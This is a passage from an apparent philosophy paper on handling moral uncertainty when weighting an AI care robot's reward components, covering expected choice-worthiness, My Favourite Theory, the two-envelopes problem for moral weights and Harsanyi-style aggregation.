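Here $p_i$ is her credence in theory $i$, and $CW_i(a)$ is the choice-worthiness of $a$ on that theory. For these conditions, MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule of choosing an option with the highest expected choice-worthiness. If the designer has a credence of 0.7 in the wellbeing theory and 0.3 in the autonomy theory, the robot's options compare as follows.

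| Option | If the wellbeing theory is true (0.7) | If the autonomy theory is true (0.3) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Keep silent | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Persuade | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot should therefore report the patient.

### Why the choice is a bet

Reporting has a choice-worthiness of 10 if the wellbeing theory is true and 0 if the autonomy theory is true. The 7 in the first row is the average of these figures, weighted by how likely the designer thinks each theory is to be true. It is not an amount of anything that reporting will achieve. A gambler values a ticket in the same way before a race, although the ticket will pay either the full prize or nothing.

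On this reading, the theories are mutually exclusive states of the world, like the possible winners of a race. For a pluralist, persuading the patient secures 4 points of wellbeing and also 4 points of autonomy. For the uncertain designer, it is worth 4 if the wellbeing theory is true and 4 if the autonomy theory is true, so she is sure of getting 4 but cannot get both.

Fundamental moral truths are usually thought to be necessary, meaning they could not have been false, but a person can still be uncertain about moral theories and bet on them, because credences measure what she has reason to believe. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should give a 7 a credence of 0.1 and pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

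MacAskill and colleagues also argue that we should not treat moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty. Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If only factual uncertainty should affect her choice, she may need to find out which kind she has before she orders dinner, and this could be worth a lot of effort. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre. The standard way to handle factual uncertainty is to maximise expected value, so they conclude that we should handle moral uncertainty the same way.

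The rule sometimes recommends an option that is wrong on every theory. In another case, a doctor, Susan, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole dose would restore Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half a dose each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as humans' welfare. If it counts for nothing, giving Anne the whole dose is best, with a value of 50, and splitting it is worth 49. If it counts equally, giving Charlotte the whole dose is best, with a value of 100, and splitting it is worth 98. Assuming that human welfare matters to the same degree on both views, giving the whole dose to either patient has an expected value of 50 and splitting it has an expected value of 73.5, so the rule recommends splitting.

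So Susan should split the dose, though she is certain that this is slightly wrong. These claims are consistent because "should" has two meanings here. According to the true moral theory, she ought to give the whole dose to one patient or the other, but given her doubts, she ought to avoid the risk of a very serious wrong. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if it is right in this second sense, which they explain as what a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would choose.

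### Following the theory one believes most

A simpler approach is to follow the theory in which one has the most credence. Edward Gracely defended this approach in 1996, and critics named it My Favourite Theory. Many people seem to deal with moral uncertainty this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live accordingly. My Favourite Theory would lead the care robot to report, as the expected-value rule does.

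The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, illustrates this objection with a choice between going up and going down, evaluated by two theories, $T_1$ and $T_2$. Suppose the agent's credence in $T_1$ is 0.6.

| Option | On $T_1$ (0.6) | On $T_2$ (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
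| Go down | 4 | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory prescribes going up, because $T_1$ is more credible and going up is better according to $T_1$. But going down would lose only one point if $T_1$ is true, whereas going up would lose three if $T_2$ is true. The objection is that this larger loss should outweigh a small difference in credence. Going down has the higher expected value if the agent's credence in $T_1$ is below 0.75.

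Gustafsson responds that three points on $T_2$ are a bigger loss than one point on $T_1$ only if the two theories measure value in the same unit, and moral theories typically don't specify how their units compare. Multiplying every figure in the $T_1$ column by ten would change nothing $T_1$ implies about the choice, but going up would then have the higher expected value. If there is no correct exchange rate between the theories, we can't claim that more is at stake on one of them, and the objection fails. My Favourite Theory needs no exchange rate, which Gustafsson counts in its favour.

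But he goes on to reject My Favourite Theory, which he and Olle Torpman had defended in 2014, because of an argument that needs no exchange rate either. Suppose you are evenly divided between $T_1$ and $T_2$, and you know that a new paper is about to raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. If it supports $T_1$, you will face the choice in the table. If it supports $T_2$, you will face the same choice with the two columns of values swapped, so that going up is worth 1 on $T_1$ and 5 on $T_2$. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory will go up in either case. If $T_1$ is true, the paper has a 0.6 probability of supporting it, so the plan of always going up has an expected value, measured by $T_1$ alone, of

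$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4.$$

Always going down is worth 4. The figures are the same if $T_2$ is true. My Favourite Theory therefore commits you to a plan that is worse than an available alternative on every theory you take seriously.

According to Gustafsson, the same argument defeats several other methods that avoid comparing theories, including those based on voting. An agent who picks an exchange rate between theories and keeps to it when maximising expected value will never follow a plan of this kind. He therefore concludes that this may be the best approach available, though he still thinks any exchange rate is arbitrary, which makes the recommendations partly arbitrary too. The other possibility he mentions is that it is irrational to be uncertain between moral theories, but this would give little help to an agent who is uncertain.

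My Favourite Theory also depends on how we count theories. Suppose the care robot's designer realises her wellbeing theory comes in three versions, which agree about the pills but differ about how to divide care between two patients. If she splits her credence of 0.7 evenly among them, each version gets about 0.23. The autonomy theory, at 0.3, is now her favourite, so under My Favourite Theory the robot should keep silent. The expected choice-worthiness of reporting is still 7, because the three versions together contribute as much as the single theory did.

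To prevent arbitrary splitting, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. This doesn't help a robot that may one day have two patients. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the splitting problem with a person who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Under My Favourite Theory, she should do an act that utilitarianism requires even if all 98 versions agree that it is wrong. Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule he rejects because it can lead people to make cyclical choices. The other is that the 98 versions belong together. In that case there is a correct way of grouping theories,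 and My Favourite Theory can use it, but the designer would still need to know what it is.

### Whether moral uncertainty should matter at all

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject any attempt to weigh rival moral theories because they think the true theory determines what we ought to do, whatever our doubts about it. On their view, someone who does what is right makes no moral mistake by ignoring the possibility that it was wrong.

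The case for taking moral doubts into account starts with choices where caution has no downside. Jane, for example, would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but she isn't certain. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't, so it seems she should order it. If she chose the foie gras, she would take a moral risk for no gain, even if eating it is in fact permissible.

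Weatherson objects to the motive that this kind of caution requires. A good person dives in to save a drowning child for the child's sake, and someone who does it only because it is right seems to care about the wrong thing. In his example, eating meat is permissible, and Martha, who would prefer steak to tofu, is fairly sure that it is. If she orders the tofu to be safe, she isn't doing it for the cow, because she doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner. She must be doing it out of concern for morality as such, which Weatherson calls a fetish.

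In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks takes the objection to be about moral worth, meaning whether a person deserves credit for an action. On the account she considers, a person deserves credit only if they act for the reasons that make the action right. Someone who hedges may fail this test by caring too much about whether the act is right, or too little about what makes it right, such as the child's distress.

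She replies that moral uncertainty can itself be a reason to act. An obstacle to doing right can give us a reason to remove it or, if we can't, to find a way around it. If a corrupt politician blocks a just law, we have a reason to vote the politician out or, if that proves impossible, to find another way to get the law passed. Not knowing what is right is also an obstacle, just as not knowing where the grocery store is makes it hard to get there except by luck. Martha therefore has a reason to settle her doubts about eating meat. If she can't, she has a reason to take the safest way of acting permissibly, which may be to order the tofu. In doing so, she responds to a genuine moral reason and can deserve credit for it.

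Weatherson could answer that Hicks assumes what Weatherson denies. Uncertainty about right and wrong is an obstacle only for someone who aims to act rightly, and he thinks a good person aims instead to help the child or spare the cow. This answer is much less convincing when the agent doesn't know which of these specific things matter. The care robot's designer could care a great deal about both the patient's health and her independence and still need to decide how the robot should act. MacAskill and colleagues add that a good person can care about doing right and also, for their own sake, about the things that make actions right. They also note that Weatherson allows us to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. If it is reasonable to act on that sort of risk, we still need to decide what to do when several such considerations conflict and we are unsure which matters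 more.

The charge of fetishism also concerns motives rather than behaviour. As Hicks points out, an action isn't fetishistic merely because a rule for hedging would recommend it; Martha could order the tofu because she likes it. The care robot's calculations therefore aren't fetishistic by themselves, and if the charge applies to anyone, it applies to the designer who chose the rule.

Another objection is that a conscientious person never knowingly does wrong, but Susan does so when she splits the drug. MacAskill and colleagues accept only a weaker principle, that a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong when she could do something she believes to be right. Susan doesn't violate this principle, because she has no belief about which of the other two options is right.

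Moral uncertainty can also lead to a regress. If we can doubt our moral theories, we can also doubt the rule for handling those doubts, and then the rule for handling doubts about that rule. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody is uncertain at every level, since people soon lose track of what the higher levels would mean. Any approach also has to apply some rule whether or not the agent accepts it. Even the rule "deal with your doubts however you see fit" applies to people who reject it. In the care robot, the rule applied regardless is the aggregation procedure, which the program follows even if its designer doubts it.

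### What the reading assumes about moral truth

The designer's credence of 0.7 is a credence that a theory is true, so the uncertainty reading assumes that moral theories can be true or false. This doesn't require moral facts to be independent of what people think or want, since a designer could believe that moral truths depend on human agreement and still be unsure what they are. The assumption does conflict with non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are desires or similar states rather than beliefs.

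Non-cognitivists agree that people can be more or less sure of their moral views, but they have trouble explaining how. The formula for expected choice-worthiness multiplies two numbers for each theory. The credence measures how sure the designer is that the theory is true, and the choice-worthiness measures how important the choice is if it is true. She could give a credence of 0.3 to a theory on which keeping silent is worth 10, or be certain of a theory on which it is worth 3. Both give a product of 3, but they are very different states of mind. A desire has only one obvious measure, its strength, which can't represent certainty and importance separately.

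MacAskill and colleagues examine several attempts to find the missing number. James Lenman proposes that to wonder whether an act is wrong is to wonder whether an improved version of oneself, better informed and cleverer, would disapprove of it. A person's certainty is the strength of her belief about what her improved self would want, and the importance of the matter is how strongly her improved self would want it. But Lenman's account cannot explain how a person can be sure what her improved self would want and still doubt whether it is right.

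Michael Ridge tries to account for moral certainty by tying it partly to how strongly a person desires to do what an ideal adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. Oddly, this implies that falling in love makes people less sure of their moral views, because their new desires make the old one relatively weaker. Measuring the desire's absolute strength would avoid this, but then depression, which weakens desires in general, would also weaken moral certainty. Yet a depressed person may lose interest in acting well without coming to doubt what acting well involves.

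Andrew Sepielli's non-cognitivist account of moral uncertainty treats certainty that an act is wrong as the strength with which someone favours blaming it, and the act's seriousness as the strength of that blame. The two can vary independently. Someone certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong strongly favours blaming it weakly, while someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a grave wrong weakly favours blaming it strongly. But if a demon threatened your family unless you favoured blaming people who break promises, you might come to favour it strongly without becoming any surer that breaking promises is wrong. It is also hard to see how to compare the strength of such an attitude with the strength of a belief, yet we can easily be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that non-cognitivists face considerable obstacles, but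 allow that a better account may be found.

Lenman's proposal leaves out too much to be an account of what moral doubt is, but it may still be good enough for a non-cognitivist who designs robots, because it gives her numbers a usable meaning. The 0.7 becomes her credence that she would side with the wellbeing theory if she were better informed and thought more clearly, and the choice-worthiness scores become estimates of how strongly she would then favour each option. Her choice is still a bet, but now on her own improved opinion. Her improved self might care about both wellbeing and autonomy, however, and the designer would then have to add a pluralist theory to her list or adopt the pluralist reading altogether.

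An error theorist, who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs but that all of them are false, has no such substitute. If she is certain of her view, her credence in every theory is 0, so the formula gives every option an expected choice-worthiness of 0. She could still read the weights as the share of people who support each theory, but she would then be adopting the disagreement reading.

### Weights that are probabilities

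On the uncertainty reading, the weights are probabilities, and the designer should set them according to how likely each theory is to be true. The choice-worthiness scores should reflect how much is at stake if a theory is true. Suppose she decides that if the autonomy theory is true, violating the patient's autonomy is three times as serious as she had thought. She should triple the scores in the autonomy column and leave her credence at 0.3. Keeping silent then has an expected choice-worthiness of 9, higher than the 7 for reporting, although she still thinks the wellbeing theory is more than twice as likely to be true.

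A component gives the agent a reason to act only if its theory is true. The autonomy column affects the robot's choice only because the designer can't rule out the autonomy theory. If she became certain that the wellbeing theory is true, she would set the weight on autonomy to 0 and could delete the column. A designer who was just as certain of pluralism would keep both columns, because she would believe that both values are real.

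## When the two readings produce the same behaviour

If a robot maximises a fixed weighted sum of its rewards, we can't tell from its behaviour what the weights mean. A pluralist could have programmed it, and so could someone who is undecided between moral theories.

Consider a designer with a credence of $C_i$ in theory $i$. The theories may measure choice-worthiness in different units, so she multiplies each theory's scores by a scale factor $s_i$, which converts them to a common unit. If $v_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on theory $i$ before this conversion, the option's expected choice-worthiness is

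$$EC(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} C_i \, s_i \, v_i(a).$$

A pluralist with trade-off weights $w_i$ would give the same option a total of $\sum_i w_i v_i(a)$. Her weights sum to 1, while the products $C_i s_i$ may not, but dividing them by their own sum fixes that:

$$w_i = \frac{C_i s_i}{\sum_j C_j s_j}$$

This divides every option's total by the same positive number, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. A pluralist with these weights and the uncertain designer would therefore build robots that make the same choices.

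Suppose the designer of the care robot has a credence of 0.8 in the wellbeing theory and 0.2 in the autonomy theory, but thinks that a point on the autonomy theory's scale represents four times as much value as a point on the wellbeing theory's scale. Multiplying each credence by its scale factor gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for wellbeing and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for autonomy, so the matching pluralist gives both values a weight of 0.5.

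| Option | Wellbeing score | Autonomy score | Uncertain designer's total | Pluralist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Keep silent | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Persuade | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 |

Both robots are indifferent between reporting and keeping silent, and both rank persuading last. If persuading scored 6 on each component, its total would be 9.6 for one robot and 6 for the other, and both would choose it.

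The designer thinks one theory is four times as likely as the other, but someone who watched the robot for long enough might work out that its weights are equal and conclude that she finds the theories equally likely. Credences of 0.99 and 0.01 would produce the same behaviour with scale factors of 1 and 99. Any positive credences can produce any positive weights, because the designer can set $s_i = w_i / C_i$, so the robot's choices reveal at most how the products $C_i s_i$ compare.

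The result also holds for policies that run over many steps, as long as every component has the same discount factor, because applying fixed weights to the rewards at each step then gives the same value as applying them to each component's discounted total.

Ecoffet and Lehman obtained a version of this result in 2021 for variance voting, a method that philosophers had proposed for single choices when moral theories have no agreed common unit. They extended the method to sequences of decisions. For each theory, their agent estimates how much choice-worthiness will follow from each action. It divides these estimates by $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely the theory's scores typically vary between actions, and multiplies them by $C_i$, its credence in the theory. It then adds the results across theories and chooses the action with the highest total. Once the $\sigma_i$ stop changing, the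 agent is maximising a weighted sum with $w_i = C_i/\sigma_i$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that training is then equivalent to training on a single reward with those weights.

Their scale factor is therefore $1/\sigma_i$. It depends on the states the agent encounters, so the same theories and credences can produce different weights in another environment. A pluralist could match the agent in either environment, but would need different trade-off weights in each. Ecoffet and Lehman also give an example in which the $\sigma_i$ never converge, though this did not happen in their experiments.

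### What the match depends on

The match requires a linear formula, a common scale, fixed credences and an agent that has no way to gather moral information.

A pluralist may reject the weighted sum. If she judges each option by its lower score, for example, her robot will persuade the patient. On the uncertainty reading, however, there is an argument for a weighted sum. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, considers theories that rank options as better or worse and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency conditions on preferences between gambles. Suppose an uncertain person's overall ranking also satisfies these axioms, along with a Pareto condition, roughly that an option is better overall if it is better on every theory. Riedener proves that we can then represent this ranking as maximising expected value across the theories.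 Someone who wants to avoid a weighted sum of the theories' values must therefore reject one of these conditions.

The common scale is harder to justify. Ecoffet and Lehman note that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second will have far too much influence on the sum. Scale factors are meant to correct for this, but if Gustafsson is right that any exchange rate between theories is arbitrary, no scale factors are correct. A pluralist avoids this problem once she has settled on her moral view, because it includes her trade-off weights. Without correct scale factors, a morally uncertain designer can still choose some and get a robot that behaves like a pluralist's, but nothing in her moral beliefs supports those factors over others.

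Credences can also change from one choice to the next. Szabo and Modgil adjust them to the context separately for each action. In one of their examples, the credences change for entering the room on the left but not for entering the room on the right. In one deliberately cautious version of the method, a high credence cannot make up for a poor fit with the context, nor can a good fit make up for a low credence. Because credences must sum to 1, lowering one may mean raising another.

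No fixed set of weights can reproduce every choice made in this way. Suppose option A scores 10 and 4 on two theories, and option B scores 11 and 5. B scores higher on both, so it wins under any fixed positive weights. But if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 when evaluating A, and 0.1 and 0.9 when evaluating B, then A gets 9.4 and B gets 5.6. A pluralist could copy this behaviour by also letting her weights depend on the action, but she would have to explain why autonomy should matter less just because the robot is considering a different option.

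Finally, the agent must have no opportunity to learn more about morality before it acts. An uncertain designer may have reason to delay a decision if waiting could help her find out which theory is true, but a pluralist who is sure of her weights has no such reason.

### Uncertainty about the trade-off weights

So far, the pluralist has known her weights, but she may be as unsure of them as Alice was when deciding how to spend her £20. In a 2016 reply to Weatherson's charge that moral hedging is fetishistic, Sepielli describes a medical review board that is unsure how patient autonomy trades off against wellbeing. He says that many cases of moral uncertainty are of this type. MacAskill and colleagues describe a government considering a carbon tax that knows the tax would make present people worse off and future people better off, but not how to weigh their interests.

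We can represent the medical board's position with a model that has two levels. At the lower level, each moral view $k$ has its own function $U_k$, which turns the whole reward vector into a number. At the upper level, the board has a credence $p_k$ in each view. If $\mathbf{v}(a)$ is the vector for option $a$, the option's overall score is

$$EC(a) = \sum_{k} p_k \, U_k(\mathbf{v}(a)).$$

Both simpler readings are special cases of this model. A pluralist who is sure of her weights has a credence of 1 in a single view. A designer who is undecided between the wellbeing theory and the autonomy theory divides her credence between two views, each of which uses only one component of the vector.

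Suppose that each of the board's views is a weighted sum and that all of them share a common scale. If view $k$ gives component $i$ a weight of $w_{ki}$, we can rearrange the overall score:

$$\sum_k p_k \sum_i w_{ki} v_i = \sum_i \Big( \sum_k p_k w_{ki} \Big) v_i$$

The expression in brackets is the average weight on component $i$ across the views. If the board is evenly divided between a view that gives wellbeing 0.9 and autonomy 0.1 and another that gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the average weights are 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for wellbeing and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4 for autonomy.

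| Option | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Expected score | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep silent | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Persuade | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns are identical, so a board certain of the weights 0.6 and 0.4 would want the same robot as the divided board, even though the divided board gives those weights no credence. The divided board is sure that the right weights are either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.3 and 0.7, and it uses their average because that gives the best expected result. The distance between the two views doesn't matter if their average stays the same, as it would with an even split between weights of 1 and 0 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

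A designer could also get the weights 0.6 and 0.4 from her credences in the wellbeing theory and the autonomy theory, with a scale factor of 1 for each. Her robot would report the patient, as the board's would. But if the wellbeing theory is true, her robot has not overridden anything of value. On both of the board's views autonomy has moral value, so the board can be sure that something of value was lost, though it doesn't know how much.

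### The two-envelopes problem for moral weights

The averaged weights of 0.6 and 0.4 depend on an assumption about scale. Each view's weights sum to 1 by convention, so a point of wellbeing and a point of autonomy together are worth the same on both views. The board may not believe this, and may know only how the two values compare on each view, which is 9 to 1 on one and 3 to 7 on the other.

We could just as well express these ratios by giving wellbeing a weight of 1 on both views. Autonomy then has a weight of 1/9 on one view and 7/3 on the other, with an average of about 1.22. Autonomy now counts for more than wellbeing, so the robot should keep silent, even though the board's credences and the ratio on each view have not changed.

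The problem is clearest when the uncertainty is symmetrical. Suppose a unit of autonomy is worth either 1/4 of a unit of wellbeing or 4 units, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Measured in wellbeing, a unit of autonomy has an expected worth of

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.5 \times 4 = 2.125.$$

But if autonomy is worth 1/4 as much as wellbeing, then wellbeing is worth 4 times as much as autonomy, and if autonomy is worth 4 times as much as wellbeing, then wellbeing is worth 1/4 as much as autonomy. Measured in autonomy, a unit of wellbeing therefore also has an expected worth of 2.125, so each value seems to be worth more than twice as much as the other.

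| What stays fixed across the two views | Weights if autonomy is worth 1/4 | Weights if autonomy is worth 4 | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight on wellbeing | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2.125 |
| The weight on autonomy | 4 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 2.125 and 1 |
| The sum of the weights | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Each pair lists the weight on wellbeing first. The robot should keep silent with the weights in the first row, should report with those in the second, and could do either with those in the third. Moving from the first row to the second multiplies one view's weights by 4 and divides the other's by 4, so that view's influence relative to the other's becomes 16 times as large.

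This problem is named after a puzzle about money. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, which averages out at 1.25 times your amount. So it seems you should swap, but by the same reasoning you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as the same sum in both cases. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, your amount is £20 when the other envelope has half as much and £10 when it has twice as much, so swapping is equally likely to lose or gain you £10.

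Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to moral weights in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In his example, we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and we are evenly divided between counting every individual equally and counting each in proportion to brain size. To keep the sums simple, he uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is then twice as good as helping the human if individuals count equally, and half as good if brain size matters. The average is 1.25 times as good, so we should help the elephants. But if we use the value of helping the elephants as the unit instead, the same calculation makes helping the human 1.25 times as good.

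Tomasik thinks the puzzle has a solution when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we are sure that only the amount of activity in certain pleasure centres of the brain matters, and we want to create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. We know the human would have 1 unit, and we think the elephants together are equally likely to have half a unit or 2 units. Their expected total is 1.25 units, so creating the elephants is better by 0.25. Starting the calculation from the elephants doesn't reverse this, because the unit stays the same.

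Moral uncertainty involves two value functions, and we can multiply either of them by 1,000 without changing the view it represents. If we multiply the function on which two elephants count half as much as a human, the human's expected value becomes 500.5 and the elephants' becomes 251. Multiplying the other function instead would favour the elephants. Tomasik concludes that we shouldn't take expected values over different moral weights. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which factions with different weights bargain over what to do.

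He also considers a pluralist view on which both brain size and being an individual matter. A creature with brain size $s$ then has the value $V(s) = f(s) + w$, where $f(s)$ is the value due to its brain size and $w$ is the value of being an individual. This view avoids the two-envelopes problem only if we already know $w$. Suppose instead that $f(s)$ is usually between 10 and 500 and that $w$ is equally likely to be 1 or $10^{100}$. The larger possibility dominates the average, so in effect only the number of individuals counts. But if we divide the whole formula by $w$, the value of being an individual becomes 1 and brain size matters again.

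*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes to keep the value of human welfare fixed. It argues that we know from our own experience how bad suffering is, and that a discovery about neurons would not make it seem any less bad. Our uncertainty about chickens is then largely about whether they have experiences like ours, which is a factual question. Suppose that chickens are equally likely to matter 1% as much as humans or not at all. With the human value fixed, a chicken has an expected weight of 0.5%, and a grant that helps 300,000 chickens does more expected good than one that helps 1,000 humans. With the chicken's value fixed instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and the grant that helps humans does more expected good. If the argument is right, we should trust only the first calculation.

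This may work for comparisons between species, but it doesn't help the care robot's designer, because wellbeing and autonomy are both human values. The essay acknowledges that if an unpleasant experience is equally likely to matter half as much as a frustrated preference or twice as much, each matters 1.25 times as much as the other in expectation when the other's value is held fixed. There may be no good reason to fix one rather than the other. The essay suggests doing the calculation once with each held fixed, then using a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral parliament.

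### Doing without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr thinks we can avoid comparing theories by leaving them out of the calculation. In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), she proposes that we divide our credence between hypotheses about how valuable the options are, as we would for any other unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. The true values are those that the correct moral theory assigns, whichever theory that is. The care robot's designer would ask how much better reporting is than keeping silent. If she thinks reporting is equally likely to be 6 units better or 2 units worse, it is 2 units better in expectation.

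Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this calculation is possible once all the hypotheses share a unit, but asks how anyone could be justified in holding such a set of hypotheses. He imagines a man who is unsure whether eating fish is permissible because he can't choose between Ross's view and that of the utilitarian Peter Singer. The man finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising the expected value of one function, and a lost manuscript in which Ross recommends another. He is now uncertain between two functions rather than two theories, as Carr suggests, but he has no more reason than before to think that a unit of one is equal to a unit of the other.

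Aboodi thinks the problem can be solved for someone who builds all the hypotheses herself. For example, Inti feels that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but she suspects this intuition is a prejudice in favour of her own species. She first assumes that the intuition is right. On a scale where a morally neutral act is worth 0, eating the fish in front of her is then worth 1, and going without is worth −1 because she would miss something she craves. Next she assumes that the intuition is wrong and, keeping the same unit, gives eating the fish −6. Going without is still worth −1, since she sees no reason to think that her frustration matters more on one assumption than on the other. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, eating has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5 and going without has an expected value of −1, so she should not eat the fish.

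Inti's conclusion depends on keeping that unit. If we multiplied both values on the first assumption by 3, eating would have an expected value of −1.5 and going without −2, so she should eat the fish. Aboodi replies that Inti isn't free to do this, because she defined both hypotheses in terms of one unit. He adds that the comparison would be justified in the same way if she thought of each hypothesis as a moral theory. Solving the problem therefore depends on whether the person has grounds for using the same unit throughout, not on leaving out theories. Someone who takes her hypotheses from rival experts usually lacks such grounds.

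Aboodi's argument gives the medical board a way to choose between the rows of the table above, but its members may choose differently. One member might have a firm sense of how much a missed dose matters but be unsure how serious it is to override a patient's wishes. She has reason to keep the weight on wellbeing fixed, so she should want the robot to keep silent. A colleague might be sure how serious it is to override a patient's wishes but unsure how much the missed dose matters. The colleague has equally good reason to keep the weight on autonomy fixed, so she should want the robot to report. They disagree about what the robot should do even though they both believe that autonomy is worth either 1/4 or 4 units of wellbeing, with equal probability.

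*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* considers a similar worry, that people who start from different fixed points may never agree, and argues that this is no worse than any other disagreement about what matters. That is a fair answer for two people each deciding for themselves, but the board has to give the robot a single set of weights.

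## Compromise and chance: why the shape of the aggregation differs

Persuading the patient to take her medication never gives the care robot the highest weighted sum of the two components, even though it seems like the natural compromise because it partly serves both her health and her autonomy. If wellbeing has a weight of $w$ and autonomy has a weight of $1 - w$, reporting scores $10w$, keeping silent scores $10(1 - w)$, and persuading scores 4 whatever $w$ is. One of the two weights must be at least 0.5, so either reporting or keeping silent always scores at least 5.

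Persuading is nonetheless on the Pareto front. Deschamps and colleagues (2024) give a similar example, a driving policy that no other policy dominates but that no choice of weights would make best. Algorithms that search only for policies that are best under some choice of weights never find such compromises. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, for instance, starts from the convex hull, which for the care robot contains only reporting and keeping silent.

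A non-linear rule can select persuading. The simplest one scores each option by its lower component, which gives 0 to reporting, 0 to keeping silent and 4 to persuading. Some published agents use a softer version that also depends partly on the higher component. Whether the designer should want such a rule depends on what the components represent.

### Tossing a coin between the extremes

Suppose the robot can also toss a fair coin, reporting the patient if it lands heads and keeping silent if it lands tails. The expected vector is

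$$0.5 \times (10, 0) + 0.5 \times (0, 10) = (5, 5),$$

which beats persuading's (4, 4) on both components.

On the uncertainty reading, this strongly favours the coin. Suppose both theories are risk-neutral, meaning that they rank gambles by expected choice-worthiness. On each theory, the flip is then worth 5 and persuading is worth 4. The designer takes only these two theories seriously, and both imply that the flip is better, so she seems to have no reason to prefer persuading. The argument needs no exchange rate, because each theory compares the two options on its own scale.

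It doesn't follow that the robot should flip a coin. The flip's expected choice-worthiness is always halfway between those of reporting and keeping silent, so the better of those two is at least as good as the flip. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, reporting is worth 7, the flip 5 and persuading 4.

A pluralist may think that a carer must not abandon either the patient's health or her autonomy. The robot overrides her wishes completely if the coin lands heads and does nothing for her health if it lands tails, so the flip is certain to leave one real value unserved. No patient ever gets the 5 and 5 in the expected vector, and this pluralist would rather persuade her. For the uncertain designer, the 0 may fall on a component that doesn't matter. If one of the designer's two theories is true, the flip has an even chance of doing what that theory recommends, whereas persuading is certain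 to fall 6 points short.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave a general argument for weighted sums in 1955, in a theorem about societies (summarised in Pivato and Tchouante 2024). Suppose that a social planner and every member of a society maximise expected utility. If the planner's ranking of gambles also respects unanimous agreement among the members, then the planner's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs.

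To adapt the theorem to the care robot, we can replace the members with the two moral theories and the planner with the uncertain designer. It then has three premises:

- Each theory's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence (adding the same chance of some third prospect to two gambles doesn't change which is better) and continuity (roughly, no result is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else).
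- The designer's overall ranking satisfies the same four axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another on every theory, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better on some theory, it is better overall. Economists call this principle ex-ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

The numbers in the theorem come from comparisons between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. If you like bananas best and coconuts least, and a strawberry is as good to you as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, then strawberries are halfway up your scale. Likewise, the wellbeing theory's 4 for persuading has to mean that persuading is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of a 10 and a 60% chance of a 0.

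Their proof is about two people sharing fruit, but it also works for the robot. We need an outcome that scores 0 on both theories, so suppose the robot could tell a gossiping neighbour instead of the doctor. Let $U(x, y)$ be the overall utility of an outcome that scores $x$ on the wellbeing theory and $y$ on the autonomy theory, and set $U(0, 0) = 0$.

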